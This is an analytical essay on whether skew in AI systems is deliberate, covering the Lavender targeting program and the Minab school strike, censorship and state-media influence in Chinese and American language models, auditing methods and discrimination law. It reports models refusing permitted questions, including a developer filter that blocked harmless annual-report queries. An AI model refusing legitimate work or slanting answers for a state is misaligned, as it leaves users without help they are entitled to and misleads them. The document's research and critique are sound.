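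The number of deaths officers were permitted to accept probably mattered more than anything in the training data. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes on homes, and each kills the target and three other people. With a 10 percent error rate, 100 of the targets are misidentified, and the strikes kill 3,000 other people. If a better program cut the error rate to 1 percent, the same number of strikes would hit 90 fewer misidentified targets but still kill 3,000 other people. Ben Daniel makes the related point that accuracy does not ensure restraint, since people can cite a weapon's precision as a reason to use it more often. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* presents the opposing case that the military uses AI to assess and reduce harm to civilians. AI could do that, but a program that estimates how many people are in a house does not set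 the number of deaths an officer may accept.

Abraham and Szor conclude that the mass killing of civilians was intentional. Israel says that it makes great efforts to avoid civilian casualties and that Hamas uses civilians as human shields, which Hamas denies. Examining Lavender's code couldn't settle this dispute, because commanders could use the same scores whether they regretted the civilian deaths or wanted them. Evidence of intent would have to come from orders and from what commanders knew. According to the officers, the program supplied names far faster than analysts could have found them by hand.

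### A school in an old record

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. Within two weeks, a preliminary American inquiry had attributed the strike to a "targeting error", according to Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

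The school building once stood inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that it was walled off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the building had separate entrances by early 2016 and that a play area is visible from 2017. The school also had its own website, but American targeting records still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

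The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst flagged the change in 2019, but the note never reached those choosing targets because the computer systems were not connected. CNN's sources later gave a more damaging account, which The New Arab summarises in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said the software for developing targets carried alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and staff repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts can be true, since the note was about this site and the alerts were about the age of the intelligence. Without the note, a planner would not have known about the school, but anyone who dismissed an alert knew that the record might be wrong.

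Whether AI played any part is still disputed. In March 2026 Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people, and noted that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a fuller account that Bloomberg published in September, citing people familiar with the Pentagon's internal review. Bloomberg reported that the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir, took in the outdated record and included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. It also reported that work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes, and that specialists in civilian harm, whose team had been cut back, did not assess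 the site.

Anthropic's language model Claude worked alongside Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, while The Decoder reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. This is consistent with Bloomberg's account, in which people made the decision after Maven recommended the site. The Pentagon could clear up much of this by publishing its findings, but Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that it planned to withhold them until after the November midterm elections.

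All these versions begin with the same wrong record. It is unclear whether the strike would have happened without Maven. A planner working through the old records by hand might also have picked the school, though slower work would have left more time for someone to look at a recent photograph.

### Training data and input data

A system learns a rule from training data, which are past cases, and applies it to input data, which are the facts about a new case. Lavender's reported civil defence labels were a fault in the training data, and so in the rule the system learned. The reported fault at Minab was in the input data. Even a perfect rule for choosing military targets would have selected the school if its record listed it as an "IRGC facility".

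A fault in the training data tends to affect many people's scores. If its training data led Lavender to associate the communication habits of civil defence workers with militants, it could raise the score of anyone in Gaza with similar habits, including people whose own records were accurate. An outdated record causes an error only about the site or person it describes, but a neglected database may contain many outdated records. If 1 percent of the records behind 1,000 recommended targets were out of date, about ten of the recommendations would be based on false information, however well the software ranked them.

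A biased rule and an outdated record also need different checks and repairs. Comparing error rates between groups can reveal a biased rule, but it would not have found one school wrongly listed in an old file. Finding that error requires comparing the record with the place as it is now. Retraining Maven on better examples would have left the school listed as a military site, and correcting the entry for one wrongly marked man in Gaza would leave Lavender's rule unchanged. Different people may also be at fault. The team that trained a system chose its labels, while an intelligence agency maintains the records and a commander decides whether there is time to check them.

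The Minab strike involved an outdated record, a failure to update and check the facts that could also have misled a planner using a paper map. The strike therefore fits none of the three causes defined for trained systems. The record was inaccurate, which rules out a system effect. Nobody has produced evidence that anyone altered it on purpose, and the error was not a skew that a trainer had inherited.

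Outdated records could also cause errors in Lavender. Abraham's sources said that it sometimes marked people who were using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. In such cases, the rule about phones might be sound but the record of the phone's owner out of date. An outdated record can also become training data. If the Americans had logged Minab as a successful strike on an IRGC base, and a later system had been trained on that log, the mistake would have influenced how the system judged other buildings with walls and courtyards.

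US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that compares new satellite images with old ones could have detected the wall, the entrances and the playground, but checking one database against another with the same outdated entry would have wrongly confirmed that the school was a naval base.

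## Finding out which cause is at work

A recent photograph of the site in Minab would have shown that the targeting record was wrong. A skew in a trained system is harder to trace, because the finished system contains no history of how it came to behave as it does. Many language models, for example, give favorable or evasive answers about the Chinese state, a skew that researchers have studied in unusual depth. Developers may have trained the models to answer this way, as Chinese law requires of companies in China, or the models may have learned it from web text that the state had already shaped. Two studies published in 2026 support different explanations.

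### Silence about sensitive subjects

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models, four Chinese and five American, 145 questions about Chinese politics. They based the questions on events that China had censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

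When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of them, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. Some answers were false. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu then tested explanations that don't involve censorship by the developer. Chinese models probably learn from more Chinese text, and decades of censorship have removed many subjects from it. If that caused the refusals, models should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. They refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Training data therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, although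 the comparison is imperfect because a model can apply what it learned in one language to another.

Chinese developers might also have less money, weaker engineering or customers who want different things. Pan and Xu tested these explanations with 30 questions that they considered less sensitive, out of the 145, including ones about Xi Jinping and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A model that refused because it was poorly built should have refused these too, but the Chinese and American models differed much less on them.

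This is good evidence against a general weakness in Chinese models, but weaker evidence against gaps in the training data. Pan and Xu chose the 30 questions using their own judgement, then checked that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, had information on each subject. Chinese text on such subjects is easy to find, so a model that refused whenever it had learned too little would show the same pattern.

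Timing is another clue, because the version of ChatGLM in the study, which refused least of the four models, came out before China's Measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. But ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins might also explain the difference. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

### Praise learned from state media

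Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, looked for the Chinese state's influence on models from American companies, which have no duty to follow Chinese rules. They first compared the nearly 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web text, with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They counted a match when two documents shared many five-word sequences.

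The researchers found 3.1 million matching documents, which was 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the state's text.

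OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers gave the companies' models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases closely enough to suggest that the training data included those phrases.

To test whether such text can change a model's answers, the team further trained copies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta whose original training included very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on other state-controlled news about similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy gave a more favourable answer about China than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. The other copies' answers also became more favourable, but less so. This comparison matters because Chinese text might be more favourable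 to China for reasons unrelated to state control. After 64,000 documents, the researchers asked each copy in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The copy trained on scripted news answered no and praised China's "people's democracy", while the copy trained on web text answered yes.

If commercial models were trained on similar text, they should also describe the Chinese state more favourably in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing each answer's original language. They judged the answer first written in Chinese more favourable 75.3 percent of the time when the question was about China, and 52.8 percent of the time when it was not.

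The researchers then repeated the comparison for 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language. Across four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, answers in the national language, compared with answers in English, tended to be more favourable to the government in countries with a less free press. This correlation can't establish a cause, since the countries differ in many other ways. But the team ruled out one alternative explanation, that models answer more favourably about every country in those languages, by also asking about the United States and China.

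### Why both studies can be right

Pan and Xu mainly measured refusals to answer, whereas Waight and colleagues measured the tone of answers. A model can learn to call China a democracy from news articles, but few news articles contain refusals, so these more plausibly come from fine-tuning or from a filter that the developer adds. Chinese developers may therefore have trained their models to refuse questions, while both Chinese and American models picked up the state's phrases from the web.

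The two causes can also act together. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 gave the more favourable answer to 99 percent of the prompts. DeepSeek may have used more Chinese text, trained the model to respect political limits, or both.

A Chinese developer who trains a model to refuse questions about Tiananmen is manipulating it deliberately, even if the law leaves little choice. If an American developer's model repeats news that the Chinese state scripted to influence readers, and nobody at the company noticed, the developer has inherited the state's manipulation. Waight and colleagues think the state's influence on language models has so far been unintentional, but they warn that states could start to seek such influence.

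### Chinese models differ from one another

Tests from later in 2026 make it harder to treat "Chinese models" as one group. For *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts promoting various claims. All the Chinese models except GLM 5.2 were 55 to 78 percentage points less likely to comply when a claim was well founded but critical of China than when it was similar but harmless. Ozerov found that DeepSeek's latest model often refuses political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse official positions instead. Counting refusals, as Pan and Xu did, would now miss much of the skew.

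Comparisons between small groups of models are also fragile. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared four Chinese models with four American ones. The gap in refusals between the groups was 18.4 percentage points wider for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests of similar severity. But about 17 of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two labelled groups of four would produce a difference at least that large. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

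### Changing one detail

Comparing a model with itself, as in the tests with paired CVs, is usually more informative. Liu and colleagues asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the names of the cities and the government. The Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the requests set in China, 24.0 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of those set in an invented place. A model that was cautious about all politics would have refused all three kinds about equally often.

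This shows that the models react to China, but Chinese regulation may not be the reason. The American models also refused 22.9 percent of the time when the setting was China, and never when it was the foreign democracy. Perhaps they treated political organising in China as dangerous for the user. The same caution could explain part of the Chinese models' behaviour, and Liu and colleagues say their design can't separate the effects of regulation, safety training and training data.

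Changing a second detail narrows the possible causes. The Chinese models refused 41.7 percent of requests that only criticised a government, but 53.7 percent of requests to organise people in *support* of one. This pattern fits earlier research on Chinese censors, who often tolerated criticism but suppressed posts that could bring people together. A simple aversion to criticism would not produce it. The models could also tell the two kinds of request apart. When the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of helping, the three models that never refused this task correctly recognised plain criticism 95.2 percent of the time.

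Investigators need to choose carefully which detail to change, because one change can alter several things at once. Switching from English to Chinese changes which training text the model draws on most, but it also suggests who is asking. Ozerov kept the question the same and told models that they were working for a company in the United States or in mainland China. Some models gave answers more favourable to China when the company was Chinese. The difference between languages that Waight and colleagues found may therefore come partly from models adapting to a presumed audience. An investigator could separate the two influences by asking in Chinese on behalf of an American company and in English on behalf of a Chinese one.

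Language can also change the form of a refusal. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the Chinese models deflected 23 percent of political requests in Chinese, for example by directing the user to official channels, but only 2 percent in English. An auditor who counted only outright refusals would have underestimated how often the models withheld help in Chinese.

### Comparing sibling models

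Comparing two versions of a model that differ in one known respect can show where a behaviour comes from. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, refused 20 questions about companies' annual reports when the researchers used it through its developer's own service, but answered all 20 when they used it through another host. The weights were the same, so the refusals must have come from something the developer's service added, most likely a filter.

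Someone must have chosen to install such a filter, but its effects can still be accidental. Eight of the 20 questions were about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Another six were about Nintendo, a video game company whose report contained nothing politically sensitive.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) compared related versions of the same model more systematically in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*. They asked DeepSeek-R1 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China, once through DeepSeek's own service and once through Amazon's cloud service. They turned every answer into a vector and measured its average distance from other models' answers to the same question. Only the version on DeepSeek's service stood out clearly from the other models. On 100 sensitive questions about the United States, neither version stood out.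 Meta's chatbot likewise gave unusual answers to questions about Meta, while the open model it was built on did not.

DeepSeek-R1's weights seem to contain some political restrictions, since CrowdStrike found refusals when it ran the model without any outside filter. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Naseh and colleagues, who found that the model's censorship persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from it. This suggests that the censorship came at least partly from training. These findings are compatible with the comparison by Arbabi and Kerschbaum, because a model can refuse some questions without standing out on average.

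The method also depends on the models chosen for comparison, most of which were Western. If all of them had learned the same phrases from Chinese state media, none would stand out. Related models often differ in ways an outsider doesn't know about, since a host can run another version of the model or add its own instructions.

The most useful sibling models are copies of a model saved before and after a particular stage of training. Such copies could help to explain DeepSeek-R1's insecure code, for example. Developers normally keep them, but few release them.

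### Searching, retraining and tracing

A search of the training data can show that a model had the chance to learn a skew, but not that it did. It also can't find what someone has removed, such as the cleared cases missing from the benefits office's file. Censored web text has the same problem on a much larger scale, because it lacks the posts that censors deleted. Data can also carry a skew without mentioning its target, so even careful screening for the target may find nothing, as *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) confirms.

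Retraining provides more direct evidence of cause. An investigator can retrain a model with the suspect data added or removed. If adding the data produces the skew, the data is sufficient to cause it. The skew in a particular model depended on the data if it disappears when that model is retrained without it.

Waight and colleagues did only the first of these. They showed that state media *can* make a model more favourable to China, but not that it explains the tone of GPT-4o, because they could not remove state media from that model's training data. They also added the state's articles near the end of their own model's training, and they acknowledge that later examples probably have more influence. OpenAI could train a new model without the matching documents, but the training data would still include articles and posts by people who were influenced by state media but did not copy its words.

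Arbabi and Kerschbaum fine-tuned a small open model on answers about China, with 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent coming from DeepSeek-R1 and the rest from Claude. The larger DeepSeek's share, the further the model moved from the other models. This relationship is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the result would have been the same whether a developer had chosen DeepSeek's answers for their politics or because they were cheap.

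Retraining on accurate records is also the best way to recognise a system effect, because a pattern caused by the system itself would remain. A benefits office can retrain a small model in minutes. Retraining one of the largest language models could cost many millions of dollars each time, so researchers use smaller models and hope the results hold for the larger ones.

Data attribution tries to trace a particular output back to the training examples most responsible for it. In its simplest form, the influence of an example is

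influence = output with all the data − output without that example.

Measuring a training example's influence by removing it works poorly when many examples repeat the same message. If a model was trained on three million documents containing state media's phrases, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each appears to have no influence. An investigator would have to remove the documents as a group, which requires already suspecting them.

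The order of training examples also makes it harder to identify the cause. Biderman and colleagues point out that later examples have more influence, so the estimate of an example's contribution depends on what the investigator holds fixed. One method estimates what an example would contribute on average if the developer shuffled the data and trained again. Another estimates what it contributed in the actual training run. An article used on the last day of training may matter little by the first method and a great deal by the second. Biderman and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse the two.

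### Why a model cannot reveal its trainer's motive

Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can run further tests. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a pattern of internal activity in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that the researchers call a "Chinese government alignment" feature. They also designed a test of how this feature affects answers about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Xinjiang. Such research can show which part of a model produces a skew, but not whether that part developed because of instructions from managers, state media on the web or both.

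This limit would remain even if researchers understood every number in a model. The trainer who deleted 667 cleared cases from district B and the archiving program that purged the same 667 left identical files. The same training procedure, run in the same way on identical files, produces identical models, so researchers could not tell from the models whether the deletion was deliberate.

In the history with uneven inspections, the finished system is slightly different because it learned fraud rates of 1 and 3 percent instead of 5 and 15. But the office needs only the ratio between the two districts' rates to divide its flags. If the system stored only that ratio, it too would be identical to the one trained on the trimmed file.

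The table compares what different tests would find in four versions of the example.

| Test | Trainer deletes B's cleared cases | Archiving program deletes the same cases | Inspectors check B more often | Fraud really is more common in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the district on a claimant's file | Flag three times as likely in B | Flag three times as likely in B | Flag three times as likely in B | Flag three times as likely in B |
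| Trace the high rate in B to training records | Recorded frauds in B | Recorded frauds in B | Recorded frauds in B | Recorded frauds in B |
| Search the training file | True records, but few cleared cases from B | True records, but few cleared cases from B | Unvisited people recorded as honest | No fault |
| Retrain on a fair new sample | Gap disappears | Gap disappears | Gap disappears | Gap remains |
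| Read logs and messages | Trainer chose cases by district and result | Program chose cases by age | Nobody altered the file | Nobody altered the file |

Probability theory expresses the same point. For any piece of evidence,

odds of intent afterwards = odds of intent before × P(evidence | intent) / P(evidence | accident).

Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 4 that someone trimmed the file on purpose. Deliberate and accidental trimming would produce the same model, so no test of the model can change those odds. The investigator then finds a log showing that the trainer selected cases by the criteria "district B" and "cleared". If such a log is 20 times as likely after a deliberate deletion as after an accident, the odds become 5 to 1, or a probability of about 83 percent.

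A model's outputs can still be evidence of deliberate manipulation when they show a detail that a particular policy predicts and that would rarely arise by accident. One example is the Chinese models' reluctance to help organise people in support of a government. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model might also have learned the reluctance from a web where such appeals were already scarce.

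To determine motive, investigators need evidence about people. They can conduct interviews and read the instructions given to those who rated the model's answers, the history of changes to the data, and messages in which staff discussed a skew or decided against a check. This evidence can also show whether a trainer never thought of a risk or knew about it and went ahead.

Some records of this kind are public. In a report on its 2025 campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, China's internet regulator says that BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies became better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. This is much more direct evidence of purpose than any refusal rate, but a regulator has reason to exaggerate its campaign's achievements. The report also can't show why BaiChuan's model refused 60 percent of the questions, because that model dates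 from 2023 and the report describes changes in 2025.

Records can also be incomplete or misleading. A lender who wanted to avoid a minority is unlikely to have written down the reason, and an innocent engineer may have deleted old logs to save space. When records are missing, an investigator may prove that a system is skewed, identify the data responsible and correct the skew, yet still not know whether anyone intended it.

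## Whether intention matters for blame, law and repair

People can correct a skewed system without knowing whether anyone intended the skew, so perhaps intention doesn't matter. Scientific American's *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident* warns that attackers could plant bias in AI systems and then deny it, but adds that "motivation may be beside the point", since any bias is a structural flaw. The argument can be spelled out like this:

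1. The people whom a system wrongly singles out lose the same whatever the cause.
2. A person's duty to prevent a harm depends on how large the harm is and how easily that person can prevent it.
3. The trainer's intention changes neither of these.
4. So intention makes no difference to what the trainer, or anyone else, ought to do.

In the two-district example, the skew puts 475 more honest people in district B through an investigation than a fair system would. They lose the same time and privacy whether the trainer or an archiving program deleted B's cleared cases.

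### What an intention adds to an injury

Those 475 people might still have different complaints. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguishes whether an act is permissible from its meaning, the significance of the agent's reasons for other people. A claimant who learns about the archiving program can complain that the office was careless. If she learns that the trainer wanted people like her investigated, she also has reason to distrust every other decision the office makes about her. Scanlon thinks that blaming someone is largely a matter of changing one's attitude to them in this way.

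In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, meaning that someone with power over them treats them as having lower moral worth. Whether an act demeans people depends on what it expresses in its society, so an act can demean people without the agent intending it. On this account, Google Photos demeaned Black people when it labelled them as apes, although nobody at Google wanted that. By contrast, a trainer who sends more inspectors to B only because the office is nearby intends the skew but may demean nobody. Hellman's view therefore supports the idea that discrimination can wrong people beyond their material losses, but not that this further wrong requires intention.

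The first premise is true of lost time, money and jobs, but people can complain about more than those losses. An office that skewed its system on purpose owes its claimants an honest account of what it did and why, as well as the compensation it would owe after an accident. The difference shouldn't be exaggerated, though. Parents in Minab lost their children, and most of their complaint would remain even if it were proved that nobody meant to hit a school.

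Whether the harm was avoidable can matter more than whether anyone intended it. If fraud really is more common in B, the office may be able to justify the extra investigations to an honest person in B, even though she loses as much as she would have under the trimmed file.

### Will the skew come back?

The third premise fails for a more practical reason, which is that the harm a system will do depends partly on what its trainer wants.

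Suppose the office corrects the skew and retrains its system every year. If the archiving program was at fault and someone has fixed it, the skew might have a 5 percent chance of returning in any later year. If the trainer who deleted the files still has the job, the chance might be 60 percent. Over five years, the expected number of additional honest people investigated in B is 5 × 0.05 × 475, or about 120, in the first case and 1,425 in the second. The percentages are invented, but anyone who accepts that a duty grows with the size of the harm has to consider such a difference. An agent's aims are evidence of what the agent will do next, which Scanlon calls the predictive significance of intent.

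Accidental skews can return too. The inspectors' habit of visiting B would produce a new skew every year without any ill will, while firing a hostile trainer might end a deliberate one for good. Whether a skew is likely to return depends on whether its source is still there, as Chinese law is for each new version of Qwen.

Different causes also need different repairs, so the cause is worth investigating, but intention only sometimes is. A fresh sample would repair the trimmed file whether or not the trimming was deliberate, but the office needs to know whether it can trust the same trainer to draw that sample.

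Nobody should have to prove intention before an office stops the harm. But intention does affect what the office owes people afterwards and who should have access to the data.

### Blame for not checking

Most of the trainers in the earlier table of mental states didn't want the skew, and their blame depends on what they suspected and what they did about it. The wilfully ignorant trainer, who arranges for the list of visits to be left out, seems at least as blameworthy as the reckless one, who uses the file despite the rumour. Both run the same risk, but the wilfully ignorant trainer also removes the chance of discovering the skew.

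Courts often treat wilful ignorance as knowledge. In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch argues that this is right only in some cases, because people avoid information for better and worse reasons. A trainer who would have launched an AI system whatever the avoided information showed is almost as blameworthy as one who knew, but somewhat more so than a trainer who would have stopped the launch and didn't look for fear of losing a contract.

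Blame is harder to judge in cases of negligence. Some philosophers, including Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman, argue that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if the ignorance results from something they knowingly did wrong. On that view, a trainer who never thought to ask about the inspections may be blameless. But a person who takes on the job of ranking claimants is also responsible for learning how such rankings go wrong, much as a surgeon can't plead ignorance of infection. Ignorance was a better excuse before researchers had published the common failures, and it is a better excuse for a small office with borrowed software than for a manufacturer with millions of patient records.

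When an engineer removes data from a file on a manager's orders, both can be fully to blame for the harm that results. Compensation, however, has to be divided, and it makes sense for whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply to pay a larger share. That will often be the vendor, since one test of a product can protect the applicants of every employer who uses it.

A company deciding whether to test may worry that a bad result will be used against it. The liability rule determines whether that worry is justified. Suppose a hiring tool has a one-in-five chance of a serious skew. A test costs $50,000, a repair costs $200,000, and rejected applicants will win $2 million if the skew remains and the law allows their claim.

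| The company is liable for a skew if | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a test and any repair |
|---|---|---|
| It knew of the skew | $0 | $90,000 |
| It should have known | $400,000 | $90,000 |
| The skew exists and has no good justification | $400,000 | $90,000 |

A rule that depends on actual knowledge makes ignorance the cheapest choice, which is a good reason for courts to treat wilful ignorance as knowledge. The other rules reward testing only if injured people sue. If one in ten skewed tools led to a successful claim, skipping the test would cost $40,000 on average, which is still less than the cost of testing. In this example, testing is cheaper only if more than 22.5 percent of skewed tools lead to a successful claim.

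### Treatment and impact in American law

Some rules in American employment law depend on intention and others do not. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids disparate treatment, or treating someone worse because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The applicant has to prove that the characteristic was a reason for the decision. In Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979), the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose under the Constitution requires the decision-maker to have acted at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, and not merely "in spite of" it. A trainer who launches a system to meet a deadline, knowing that it will harm a minority, does not have such a purpose.

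Title VII also covers disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral falls more heavily on one group. Suppose a screening tool passes 300 of 1,000 White applicants and 210 of 1,000 Black ones. The Black pass rate is 70 percent of the White one, below the 80 percent that federal agencies have long used as a rule of thumb. The case then has three steps:

1. The applicants must prove that this particular tool caused the difference.
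2. The employer must prove that the tool is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If it succeeds, the applicants can still win by proving that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

The Supreme Court first recognised Title VII claims that need no proof of intent in Griggs v. Duke Power in 1971. The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Court held that good intentions did not make the requirements lawful. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, applies the same idea to AI. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she asks of any screening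 device whether it measures what the job requires. The same question applies to a proxy label.

Disparate impact law covers unexamined bias, as well as deliberate manipulation when nobody can prove intent. It covers built-in error only when the employer can't justify the tool or has refused a better one.

### The retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it national policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts" and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority (Chang 2026). Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the EEOC then took down a 2023 document encouraging employers to check AI tools for unequal effects. In September 2025 the EEOC announced that it would end investigations based solely on disparate impact, according to a protest letter from Congressman Bobby Scott. In December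 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the law against discrimination by recipients of federal money.

In June 2026, the Justice Department's lawyers set out the legal theory behind this policy in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. They argued that unequal results should lead to liability only when they point to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. They would presume hiring tests to be job-related and require an employer to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. They worry mainly that employers who fear lawsuits will make decisions based on race, and they cite Ricci v. DeStefano, in which New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done better.

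That worry has some basis, but the proposed reading would exclude many of the cases disparate impact was meant to cover. An employer that trained its tool on past managers' ratings, without checking whether those managers underrated women, could easily call the tool rational, and there would be no intent to uncover because nobody intended the bias. The reading is also hard to reconcile with Griggs, where the employer lost although the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. According to Husch Blackwell's summary, former agency leaders object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in Ricci that no other justice joined, and that its standard contradicts both Title VII and Supreme Court precedent.

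The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims. The EEOC has also moved to withdraw the 1978 guidelines that explain how employers can validate a test with unequal results. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October 2026 that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The published timetable projected a final decision in November and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

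Under the policy, rejected applicants therefore keep most of their rights but no longer have an agency to investigate for them. Their claims are less likely to succeed, which reduces the financial reason to test the AI systems.

American law also limits the repairs an employer can make. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex, so the separate thresholds that Chouldechova suggests considering for risk scores would be illegal in hiring. Replacing a poor label is legally safer because the new label applies to everyone. But the Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, intention would matter more for the repair than for the original harm, because an employer could change a label to measure ability better but could not make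 the identical change in order to pass more Black applicants.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's 2023 lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen applicants, is a closely watched test of these rules. Mobley and the applicants who later joined him allege that the software discriminates by race, sex, age and disability. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claim continue, according to *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*. In 2024 she also accepted that a software vendor could be liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she preliminarily certified the age claim as a nationwide collective action, which lets other applicants over 40 join.

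Workday then argued that federal age law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have held the same, HR Dive notes. Lin rejected that argument in March 2026, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she had also allowed claims under California law, and a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their employment history. These rulings decide which claims can proceed and don't establish that the software discriminates.

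Workday calls the claims false. In a statement carried in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the company said that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", and that it tests its products rigorously. The first point answers a charge of disparate treatment, but it is a weak answer to disparate impact, since qualifications and gaps in a CV can vary with age, sex or disability.

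The second point is hard for outsiders to check. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday need not hand over its bias-testing data, because the company's lawyers had curated it and attorney-client privilege protected it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). The court also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because the customers own it under their contracts with Workday (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The applicants have to prove that the software caused unequal results, but the employers who rejected them own the records that would show this.

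Under the ruling on privilege, a company can test for bias under its lawyers' supervision without giving opponents the results, so fear of disclosure is no longer an excuse for not testing. But the company generally can't rely on privileged tests in its defence while keeping them secret. The protection also does little for the applicants if the company finds a skew and leaves it in place.

### European law and the delayed AI Act

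European Union law doesn't require proof of intention even for direct discrimination, which is less favourable treatment on a ground such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The defendant can justify the rule by showing that it has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. This necessity test is much stricter than the "rational" test that the American government now favours.

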